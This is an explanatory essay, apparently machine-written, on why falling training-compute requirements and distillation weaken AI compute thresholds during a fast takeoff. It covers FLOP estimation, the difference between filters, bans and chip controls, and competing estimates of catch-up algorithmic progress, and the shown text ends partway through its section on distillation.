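# How falling compute requirements weaken AI compute thresholds during a fast takeoff

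## What a compute threshold controls and why it weakens

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a size of chip cluster, above which a legal duty or a ban applies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make an AI model. The European Union has a compute threshold in force, and a US executive order contained one until January 2025. The idea is that the most capable models need very large clusters of specialised chips, which a government can find and count. But the compute needed for any fixed level of capability keeps falling, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model in one year may miss some a few years later. A takeoff is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster, usually because AI systems do the research. During a takeoff, a threshold could start to miss dangerous models within months or weeks.

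### Counting operations

Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP measures the amount of work done, and FLOP per second measures how fast a chip does it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the first to the distance a car has covered and the second to the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor that performs 312 trillion operations per second, does about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

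A model uses compute first in training and then in inference, when the finished model is run. During training, the model processes a large body of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, Pistillo and colleagues cite about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^11 for a single inference, a ratio of a trillion to one. Heavy public use can push total inference compute above training compute, but one user running one copy needs very little. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train and only a few to run. A government can therefore keep a capability from spreading far more easily before the training run than after it.

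A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. As the model reads the token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP, according to the appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much compute, or another 4 FLOP, according to *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a real model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.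 Mixture-of-experts models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these active parameters.

The formula gives a rough estimate. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations of three of Meta's Llama 2 models component by component and got totals 12% to 20% higher than the formula's. The European Commission accepts an error of 30%. Errors of this size change little, because the declines in required compute that matter for a threshold are tenfold or more.

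One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, the successor to the A100, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed. This method requires no information about the model except how long the chips ran.

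### Why regulators count compute

Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists. They can, however, know its training compute in advance. A company about to tie up tens of thousands of GPUs plans the run carefully, so Heim and Koessler expect it to have a good estimate before it starts. That is early enough for a duty to guard the model against theft to apply during training. A cloud provider can check the figure from its own usage data without seeing the model's design or its training text. The European Commission also points out that compute combines model size and data size into a single number, so the law needs one threshold instead of two.

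Compute also tracks capability, though loosely. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows, in regular patterns called scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Because these relationships are all imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They still prefer it to a test score as a first criterion, because a developer may be able to tune a model to stay under a score without making it much less useful, whereas using less compute with the same methods makes the model worse. This argument assumes that methods stay the same, but they improve every year.

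Heim and Koessler estimate that, at an assumed rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million, so a threshold at that level does not affect universities and small firms. The chips are also scarce, and Barnett describes a supply chain in which a small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips. This makes the chips a chokepoint through which a government can control AI development.

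### Filter, ban and chip control

The same count of operations can serve quite different purposes, and falling compute requirements do not hurt them equally.

A threshold can serve as a filter that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and report the results. Those results, rather than the FLOP count, then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to be used for little else. If the threshold is too low, developers test some harmless models unnecessarily, which is a tolerable mistake.

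A ban forbids all training above the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper advocating an international mechanism for pausing AI development, proposes this use because compute lets governments step in before uncontrollable capabilities emerge. This use is much more demanding, because a single dangerous model below the threshold is enough to defeat the ban.

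Governments can also control the chips themselves, by limiting who may buy them or by setting a threshold on the size of a cluster rather than of a training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) mentions two possible aims of such controls, holding back a rival state and keeping dual-use systems from malicious groups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests giving access to the newest chips only to those who accept oversight, so that the chips' scarcity would encourage compliance.

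In practice, a ban depends heavily on controlling chips. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a regime that would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. To enforce this, states would move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that lets smaller runs reach the same capability, and check one another's compliance. Running existing models would stay legal.

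Barnett gives two conditions for such a threshold to work. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters to train, and the models that someone can train below the threshold must not be dangerous. Dangerous models include those that could substantially help to build a catastrophic successor, or that someone could modify to do so, so the safe limit is well below the point at which a model could cause direct harm.

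The two conditions can fail separately, and each failure needs a different fix. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous capability to 5 × 10^25. A company can then lawfully train the model in a monitored data centre. The government can fix that by lowering the threshold, if it notices in time. Now suppose the requirement keeps falling until a cluster too small to be monitored is enough. Lowering the threshold doesn't help in that case, because nobody is counting operations on that cluster. The government has to find and monitor smaller clusters, and there are many more of those. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if requirements fall threefold per year, a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. In Barnett's end point, a single consumer graphics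 card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and control through compute would likely be infeasible.

Researchers need compute to develop and test better methods, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* points out, so restricting compute may also slow the fall in compute requirements that weakens the threshold.

### Who gains when compute goes further

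*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of who benefits from rising compute efficiency. The performance a developer can reach depends on how much it invests in training compute, and the same investment buys more performance over time. This is because chips deliver more operations per dollar and because algorithmic efficiency improves, so that better methods and data achieve the same performance with fewer operations.

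The rise of the curve has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more actors can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment achieves higher performance, which benefits everyone, including those who already spend the most.

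Cheaper chips and better algorithms affect a FLOP threshold differently, which the combined curve doesn't show. Cheaper chips don't change the number of operations needed for a given capability, but more developers can afford enough compute to reach the threshold, so the regulator has more work. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, so developers can reach the same capability while staying below the threshold.

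Pilz and colleagues describe how a capability, X, spreads among a large compute investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first nobody can train a model with X. After some progress the large investor can, then the company, and eventually the individual, but by then the large investor has moved far beyond X. The large investor gets there first because performance rises with compute and, they assume, all actors have the same methods. In practice, the biggest developers have further advantages. They have raised their spending faster than anyone else, they hire many of the people who find better methods, and they increasingly keep those methods to themselves. GPT-4, the first training run above 10^25 FLOP, showed previously unknown abilities in mathematics and coding.

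This is why a filter can stay useful while the compute needed for X falls. It has to cover the developers who encounter a new danger first, and those are still the ones with the largest runs. Detecting X in those runs gives society time before X reaches everyone else, which Pilz and colleagues regard as the critical period for building defences. Early detection doesn't help a ban in this way, because a ban also has to stop mid-sized companies and individuals, and the access effect adds to their number every year.

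A ban may even deprive governments of the warning they get when the largest developers reach a capability well before others. If the law caps the largest developers' compute, the performance effect still lets them build better models within the cap, but they no longer run far ahead of everyone else. Pilz and colleagues find that a ceiling on performance lets smaller actors catch up, and a legal ceiling on compute should have a similar effect. Chip controls are an intermediate case. A state that denies chips to a rival can keep its relative lead, since it also gains from each improvement, but a lead is not much help if the purpose is to deny a terrorist group one particular capability.

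Large investors usually reach new capabilities first, but there are exceptions. Specialised models can be risky even at small scale. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total, and related biological tools might help someone design a weapon. Developers also overlook things in their own models, so they may discover a danger only after release. And if a company publishes its model's parameters, or a thief copies them, others get the capability without training anything.

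Some critics reject fixed thresholds even as filters. Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should only be a first filter, followed by capability tests, and that they expect the link between compute and risk to loosen gradually. This seems a fair answer for ordinary progress, because a regulator can revise the threshold every year or two, but it is much less reassuring for a takeoff, when nobody can count on gradual change.

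### A worked example

This example assumes that a dangerous capability first appears in a model with one trillion parameters and 10^27 FLOP of training compute. The figures are round and describe no actual system. If all the parameters are active for every token, the rule of thumb implies about 170 trillion training tokens. On H100s running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, training would take about 230,000 chips for 100 days, and a project of that size is hard to hide.

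How long the capability stays within reach of a threshold depends on five quantities:

- the rate of decline, that is, the factor by which the least training compute that reaches this capability falls each year
- the saving from copying, when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of the first one (distillation) instead of starting from nothing
- the smallest hardware that can run the finished model
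- the amount of training that small or scattered clusters can do without entering a monitored data centre
- the speed-up in a takeoff, which compresses the calendar for the other changes

For the first two there is a simple expression. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year and copying divides it by a further factor d, then after t years

compute needed = 10^27 ÷ (g^t × d)

Barnett cites published estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60. With g = 3 and no copying (d = 1), the compute needed for the capability falls below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP after about 2.1 years and below one of 10^25 after about 4.2. With g = 60, it falls below 10^26 in under seven months. Multiplying by d may count the same saving twice, because a measured rate of decline may already include models that learned from stronger ones.

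## Estimating how fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls

Published estimates of how fast the required compute falls each year differ by more than a factor of ten. This is partly because researchers disagree about how quickly AI methods improve, but much of the spread comes from measuring different quantities with little public data.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The rate of decline in the worked example is also called catch-up progress. If one company reaches a capability with 10^27 FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 10^26, catch-up progress was 10x that year. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods and data bring to the most capable models at a given amount of compute. It helps predict how soon the leading companies will reach a new capability.

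How long a threshold holds depends on catch-up progress. In the worked example, the dangerous capability already exists, and the government needs to know when other developers can reproduce it below the threshold. Catch-up progress is also easier to measure, because the measurement requires only each model's release date, test scores and training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing, for example, how well the methods of 2012 would have performed with today's compute. Nobody has run that experiment, so researchers extrapolate from smaller ones.

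The two rates can differ widely. Followers know that the capability is possible, they may have learned how the leader achieved it, and they can train on the leader's outputs. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold among those models. In the same data, the least compute that any major developer used to reach a fixed and fairly low score fell by a factor of 50. Looking only at the best models might therefore hide how much methods matter.

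With a rate in hand, the time is simple to calculate. Setting g^t, the fall after t years at a yearly rate of g, equal to the total fall G and taking logarithms gives

t = ln G ÷ ln g

At 10x a year, a hundredfold fall takes ln 100 ÷ ln 10, or 2 years. With G = 2, the formula gives the halving time, which many papers report instead of a yearly rate. The halving time is 7.6 months at 3x a year, 3.6 months at 10x and 2 months at 60x. The wait depends on the logarithm of the rate, so the same proportional error in the rate changes the wait by a smaller percentage when the rate is high. Going from 3x to 6x shortens the wait by 39%, while going from 10x to 20x shortens it by 23%.

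### A statistical estimate: about 3x a year

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation that relates a model's performance to its number of parameters, its amount of training data and its date, which stands in for everything that improved apart from size. One can use the equation to calculate how much smaller a training run could be a year later for the same performance.

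*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, or a 2.7x reduction per year, which most authors round to 3x. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3x down to 1.8x per year. It also cites a similar rate for image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet halved every 9 months.

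This estimate covers past progress in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and its data end in 2023. It leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason step by step. Those stages have since become a major source of new capability.

The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is doubtful. The developers with the largest training runs may also have better methods, and the equation can then attribute an improvement to the wrong cause. Parker Whitfill raised this objection in 2025 and argues that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. A co-author of the 2024 paper calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. With updated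 data, the essay gives the paper's interval as 1.5x to 64x a year, which is too wide to rule out much.

### Lines through the most efficient models: 16x to 60x

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took a more direct approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He looked at models released from March 2023 to September 2025, using Epoch's estimates of their training compute. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests. At each level of the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he picked out the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model had. He then fit a line to the logarithm of these models' training compute over time. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up progress at that level.

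For example, 31 models in Scher's data reached a score of 30, and five of them set a record for the least training compute used to do so. The first of the five came out on 24 December 2024 and the last on 10 September 2025, 260 days (0.71 years) later. The line fitted through them falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or 0.87 over the 0.71 years. The least compute for a score of 30 therefore fell roughly sevenfold (10^0.87 ≈ 7.4) in under nine months. At the same rate, it would fall 16.6-fold (10^1.22) in a full year.

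Twelve levels had at least two record-setters, enough to fit a line. The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16x. Scher's mean, weighted toward the levels he trusted more, is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

The higher figure depends heavily on one level, a score of 45, where the line falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year. Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute, was the first model to reach that level. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with an estimated tenth of the compute or less, though nobody had invented methods in that week that cut compute tenfold. Dropping this level and keeping Scher's other weights lowers the weighted mean from 57x to about 25x. The median barely changes, so it is the better summary of his data.

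Scher checked his result against two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 72 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12, or 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher adds 10% for post-training to reach 8.6 × 10^24. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about 7.5 months later, outperformed the older model after only 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training. That elevenfold reduction corresponds to about 47x a year. Scher chose the pair because both models were close to the most efficient of their time, so the comparison confirms that such rates occur but is weak evidence of how common they are.

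His overall estimate for the near future is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. This is below his headline figure because he allows for the lower estimates in earlier work.

### Objections to the faster estimates

Among several challenges to Scher's post, one reader argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B drove the result. Their developers are widely believed to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so a decline measured from either model partly reflects that inefficiency. When Scher removed both models and recalculated, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted mean fell to 44x. The reader withdrew the claim but remarked that two data points should not make that much difference.

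Developers may also tune newer models to do well on the standard tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. A small recent model can then match an older, larger one on the index without being as capable in practice. Scher acknowledged this as an important limitation but did not correct for it. The compute needed for the dangerous capabilities that a threshold is meant to catch probably falls somewhat more slowly than the compute needed for a test score, because developers have little reason to tune their models for tasks such as helping to build a weapon.

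Data on closed models are missing too. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and perhaps with less compute, but Scher left it out because there is no good estimate of its training compute. Starting that line with o1 instead of Grok 3 would have made it less steep. The overall effect of such gaps is unclear. The reader who had objected to Grok 3 thought that missing models would usually make catch-up progress look slower than it is, because they include some of the most efficient models.

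The last objection is that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, need less training compute for a given score partly because they use more compute at inference. Qwen3-30B-A3B produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, while Qwen2.5-72B produced 8.5 million. Scher replied that inference is cheap compared with the budgets of many malicious actors, and pointed to a study in which a language model developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. His critic answered that today's tasks are cheap but truly dangerous ones may not be. The critic is right that the total compute needed for a capability falls more slowly than the training compute. But a threshold on training compute doesn't count inference compute, so a developer can still get below it by shifting compute from training to inference.

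The exchange ended with two forecasts of how far the compute needed to match one model's score would fall in a year. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 65.9 on the index at its release on 29 September 2025, after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute for a score of 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20x fall. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, predicted about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 12.7x fall, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, or a fall of between 63x and 3.8x. Shah added that the fall in compute for a given index score tends to overstate what he would call catch-up progress.

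The forecasts came due last month, but they can't be checked directly against the index because Artificial Analysis has changed it since 2025, moving it to version 4.3 in September 2026. At the end of that month the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. No model therefore reaches 65 on the current scale with any amount of compute, which reflects the new scale and not a lack of progress. A fair test would score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the current version, find the model that matches it with the least training compute, and estimate that compute. Until someone does this, neither forecast counts as evidence for or against a particular rate. Still, a critic of the 60x figure made a forecast well above 3x.

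### What other methods give

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues combined many tests into one capability score and assumed a simple relation:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used families of models whose members differ mainly in size. They could then calculate b for every other model and see how fast it rises. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives the logarithm of the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. The estimate of k is the weak point, because it comes from just 12 of Meta's Llama models.

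The main estimate in Epoch AI's essay is that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls 6x a year, with intervals ranging from 2x to 50x depending on the model family. An ordinary regression on the same kind of data gave 20x. Epoch also fitted lines to record-setting models, as Scher did, and got a central estimate of 10x, with individual results from 2x to 400x. Epoch's main method excluded models that learned from stronger ones. Scher objects that estimates of catch-up progress should include such models, because developers who are catching up will use whatever help they can get.

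Prices also give an estimate of the rate. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance falls 5x to 10x a year. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the fall was about 3x a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. But this measures the cost of running models, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training it for longer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay, attributes most of the 3x to small models that learned from ever better large ones. The agreement with the 3x estimate for pretraining may therefore be a coincidence.

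The study by Mertens and colleagues helps explain why careful researchers get such different estimates. They estimated that improvements in methods shared by all developers let models of late 2024 reach the same score as models of early 2023 with 7.5x less compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate was roughly 3.5x a year. The minimum compute for a fixed score fell faster. Among major developers it fell 50-fold, or about 6x a year if the fall took the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold, or about 60x a year over the same period.

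So average progress of 3x and catch-up progress of 60x can both be true of the same models and the same test. A ban has to restrain even the most efficient developer, so the higher figures are more relevant to it. But the most efficient model in a large sample is partly the result of luck and specialisation. Mertens and colleagues found that even among models from the same developer and period, one at the 90th percentile turned compute into test performance 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. As more small developers release models, the lowest compute used to reach a given score will fall partly because there are more models and partly because methods improve. The study also measured the 50-fold and 8,000-fold falls at a low score, and the compute needed for a capability that now takes 10^27 FLOP may fall at a different rate.

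Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10x a year, post-training included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Its author says the guess could change from day to day. He believes in a rate of several times a year mainly because quite different methods give one, and individual cases do too. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on a standard knowledge test, which implies a rate of 2x to 5x a year.

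### Savings that depend on scale

All of these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a 2025 paper by Sanderson and colleagues, distinguishes compute-independent methods, which save about the same share at any size, from compute-dependent methods, which save a larger share in larger runs. If much of past progress was compute-dependent, a small cluster gains less from it than the yearly rates suggest.

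Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models from scratch. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced from 2017 on. For each design, they trained models ranging from about 1.6 million to 20–30 million parameters and recorded how prediction error fell as compute rose. They could then compare how much compute each design needed to reach the same error.

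In the first version of the paper, which Epoch AI's essay quotes, the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. The current version gives factors of 7.9 and 29. The saving grows by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in compute according to the first version's figures, and by about 2.4 according to the current version's fitted lines. By contrast, most of the individual refinements that came after the Transformer saved less than a factor of two each, and the saving stayed about the same at every size the team tried.

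The very large savings come from extending these lines far beyond the data. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the first version gave a total saving of over 20,000x. The current version puts the total at 3,360x for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is typical of 2023. It attributes 88% of that saving (on a logarithmic scale) to two compute-dependent changes, the switch to the Transformer and a correction, published in 2022, to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. No LSTM run in the experiments used more than about 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation spans at least five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes is off by 25%, the total could be anything from 485x to 35,860x. The team ran its final experiments in three days on eight older data-centre processors, so a larger test would be well worth the money.

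Compute-dependent savings can also look like progress when there is none. Suppose every developer adopted the Transformer in 2018 and nobody invented anything afterwards. Training runs would still grow each year, and as they grew, an LSTM would need an increasingly large multiple of a Transformer's compute to perform equally well. A researcher who compared each year's models with the LSTM would report steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of models improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

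This is a serious problem for the 3x estimate, since its data run from 2012 to 2023 and include the switch. It affects the results of Scher and of Mertens and colleagues much less, because their models are nearly all recent Transformers and developers really achieved the fall in compute they report at a fixed score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that current estimates assume the savings don't depend on scale, and calls for measurements at several scales.

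### What this means for small clusters

Past progress may have helped small training runs far less than the headline rates imply. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 over a decade in which hardware improved by about 32x. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from running the chips more efficiently, 5x from better learning algorithms and 8x from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, together by 40x in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. The division is the author's rough guess, but even if the whole 600-fold saving came from algorithms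 and data, the rate would be only 2.5x a year.

The decline could also slow down. A future method that saves 10x in a run of 10^27 FLOP, and depends on scale as strongly as the Transformer did, would save only 10 ÷ 2.4^2, or 1.7x, in a run of 10^25 FLOP. In a run of 10^24 FLOP, it would need more compute than the old method. In the worked example, the required run keeps shrinking, so later methods of this kind would save less and less. A government would then have more time between when a capability's requirement drops below 10^26 FLOP and when an unmonitored cluster could train it.

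This argument offers limited reassurance because it applies only to future methods, and nobody knows how many of those will depend on scale. The Transformer is already public, so everyone has whatever savings it brings at 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size is small by the standards of the worked example but about a million times larger than the largest experiment in the study. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought treats scale-dependence as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress will not work unless compute is limited as well, because larger runs would keep getting bigger savings from methods that everybody knows.

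### Better data as the rival explanation

Comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later, gives a second reason to doubt that a long series of algorithmic discoveries produced these rates. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but according to Epoch AI's essay, the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the improvement came from better training data. Early developers used web text with little selection, while developers now filter it heavily, pay experts to write more, and use strong models to generate examples for the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars a year on this, which suggests that it helps substantially.

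Patel and Han tested the idea experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They compared two changes. One replaced the GPT-2 recipe with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, which includes newer optimisers and many smaller changes. The other replaced OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, with modern collections such as UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select useful text. Better data accounted for most of the gain. Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that all the work on models was therefore much less important.

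Some evidence points to a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web collections differed by no more than a factor of three in training efficiency, although the makers of the best new collection claimed a tenfold gain. Some studies also found fast progress even though they tried to exclude models that had learned from stronger ones. Millidge himself thought in August 2025 that new algorithms had begun to contribute more, for example in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from trial and reward.

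The two explanations are compatible, and which one matters more may depend on the measure. Gundlach and colleagues measured prediction error on one fixed collection of text, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data, which do show up in scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Epoch AI's essay adds that models improved considerably over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Data quality therefore seems the more important factor in the recent rates of 10x and above, which are all based on test scores.

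Savings from better training data weaken a compute threshold, because a good dataset is a file that a developer with a small cluster can use as well as a developer with a large one. These savings might depend on scale too, but nobody has shown that they do. Secrecy slows their spread, because companies don't share the material they buy from experts. Mertens and colleagues found that private techniques, including high-quality datasets, contributed about as much to efficient small models as shared progress did.

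### Low, middle and high rates for the worked example

No single rate deserves much confidence, so the worked example uses three. The low rate, 3x a year, matches the 2024 estimate for pretraining and the average improvement that Mertens and colleagues found. It is the right choice if test scores exaggerate progress or if new methods work poorly in small runs. The middle rate, 10x, is the best guess in Epoch's essay and is slightly below Shah's forecast and Scher's median. The high rate, 60x, comes from Scher's weighted mean, and the 8,000-fold fall that includes small developers gives about the same rate.

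| Yearly rate | Halving time | From 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP | To 10^25 FLOP | To 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60x | 2 months | 6.7 months | 13.5 months | 20 months |

The middle rate is the most sensible one for planning. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses the capability one year after it first appears. The high rate is better as a stress test, because it rests on a few record-setting models observed for about two years, and the evidence gives little reason to expect it to continue much longer than that under ordinary conditions. But a ban that fails at the high rate is still risky, because one developer who progresses that fast is enough to make it fail.

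The rates also differ in how much they include of the compute saved when models learn from stronger ones. The data behind the 10x and 60x figures include such models, so d, the separate factor for copying in the worked example's formula, should stay at 1 when g takes either value. The 3x figure for pretraining leaves out most of that saving, so a separate factor is justified with it.

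## Counting the saving from learning from a stronger model

The factor d in the worked example's formula is the saving from distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The evidence on d is thin, but it suggests that distillation cuts the training compute needed for a given level of broad ability several-fold, and cuts it much further for a narrow skill such as competition mathematics.

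### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer collects a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, sends them to the teacher and records the answers, including the reasoning if the teacher shows it. It can throw away bad answers, for instance code that fails its tests. The student then trains on the rest. At each point in a recorded answer, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that the teacher wrote. In other words, training reduces this loss, summed over all tokens in the answer:

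loss = −Σ ln p_student(teacher's token | prompt, answer so far)

A token from the teacher adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the student gives it a probability of 0.9. Pretraining on web text uses the same formula, so this kind of distillation needs better text but no new methods.

The word originally had a stricter meaning, which Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, traces to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In that version, the student matches the teacher's probability for every token v in the vocabulary, so the loss has a second sum over v:

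loss = −ΣΣ p_teacher(v | prompt, answer so far) × ln p_student(v | prompt, answer so far)

Suppose the teacher gives "large" a probability of 60% as the next word, "big" 30% and "huge" 10%. A recorded answer contains only one of these words, while the full probabilities show that all three are acceptable and how likely each is, so the student learns more from each token. But the paid interfaces to closed models don't provide the necessary probabilities, as Lambert points out, so outsiders have to train on text. With an open-weight teacher, anyone can compute the probabilities.

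The student model saves compute because the teacher's developer has already done the search for answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, and most of the compute goes into generating those attempts, many of which fail. The student only has to train on the recorded answers that this search produced.

Researchers disagree about how much of the search a student can skip. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), Millidge argues that developers mostly use a teacher's answers as a starting point, before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Millidge argues that the large gains come from the reinforcement learning, where the model has to learn from its own attempts because another model's attempts don't fit. The starting point isn't essential, since DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model with reinforcement learning alone, though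 less efficiently. Lambert also thinks large-scale reinforcement learning makes distillation harder to rely on.

But a teacher can also help with the later stage. Millidge says that this stage is usually limited by a lack of varied tasks and reliable grading, and a strong model can supply both. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that other developers may collect reinforcement learning tasks in the same way. The student's developer still has to spend compute on the student's own attempts but wastes fewer of them.

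### What researchers have measured

An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, a saving of about 33x. This overstates the saving at equal ability, because a slightly weaker BERT would have taken less compute to train. BERT also did much simpler work than today's models.

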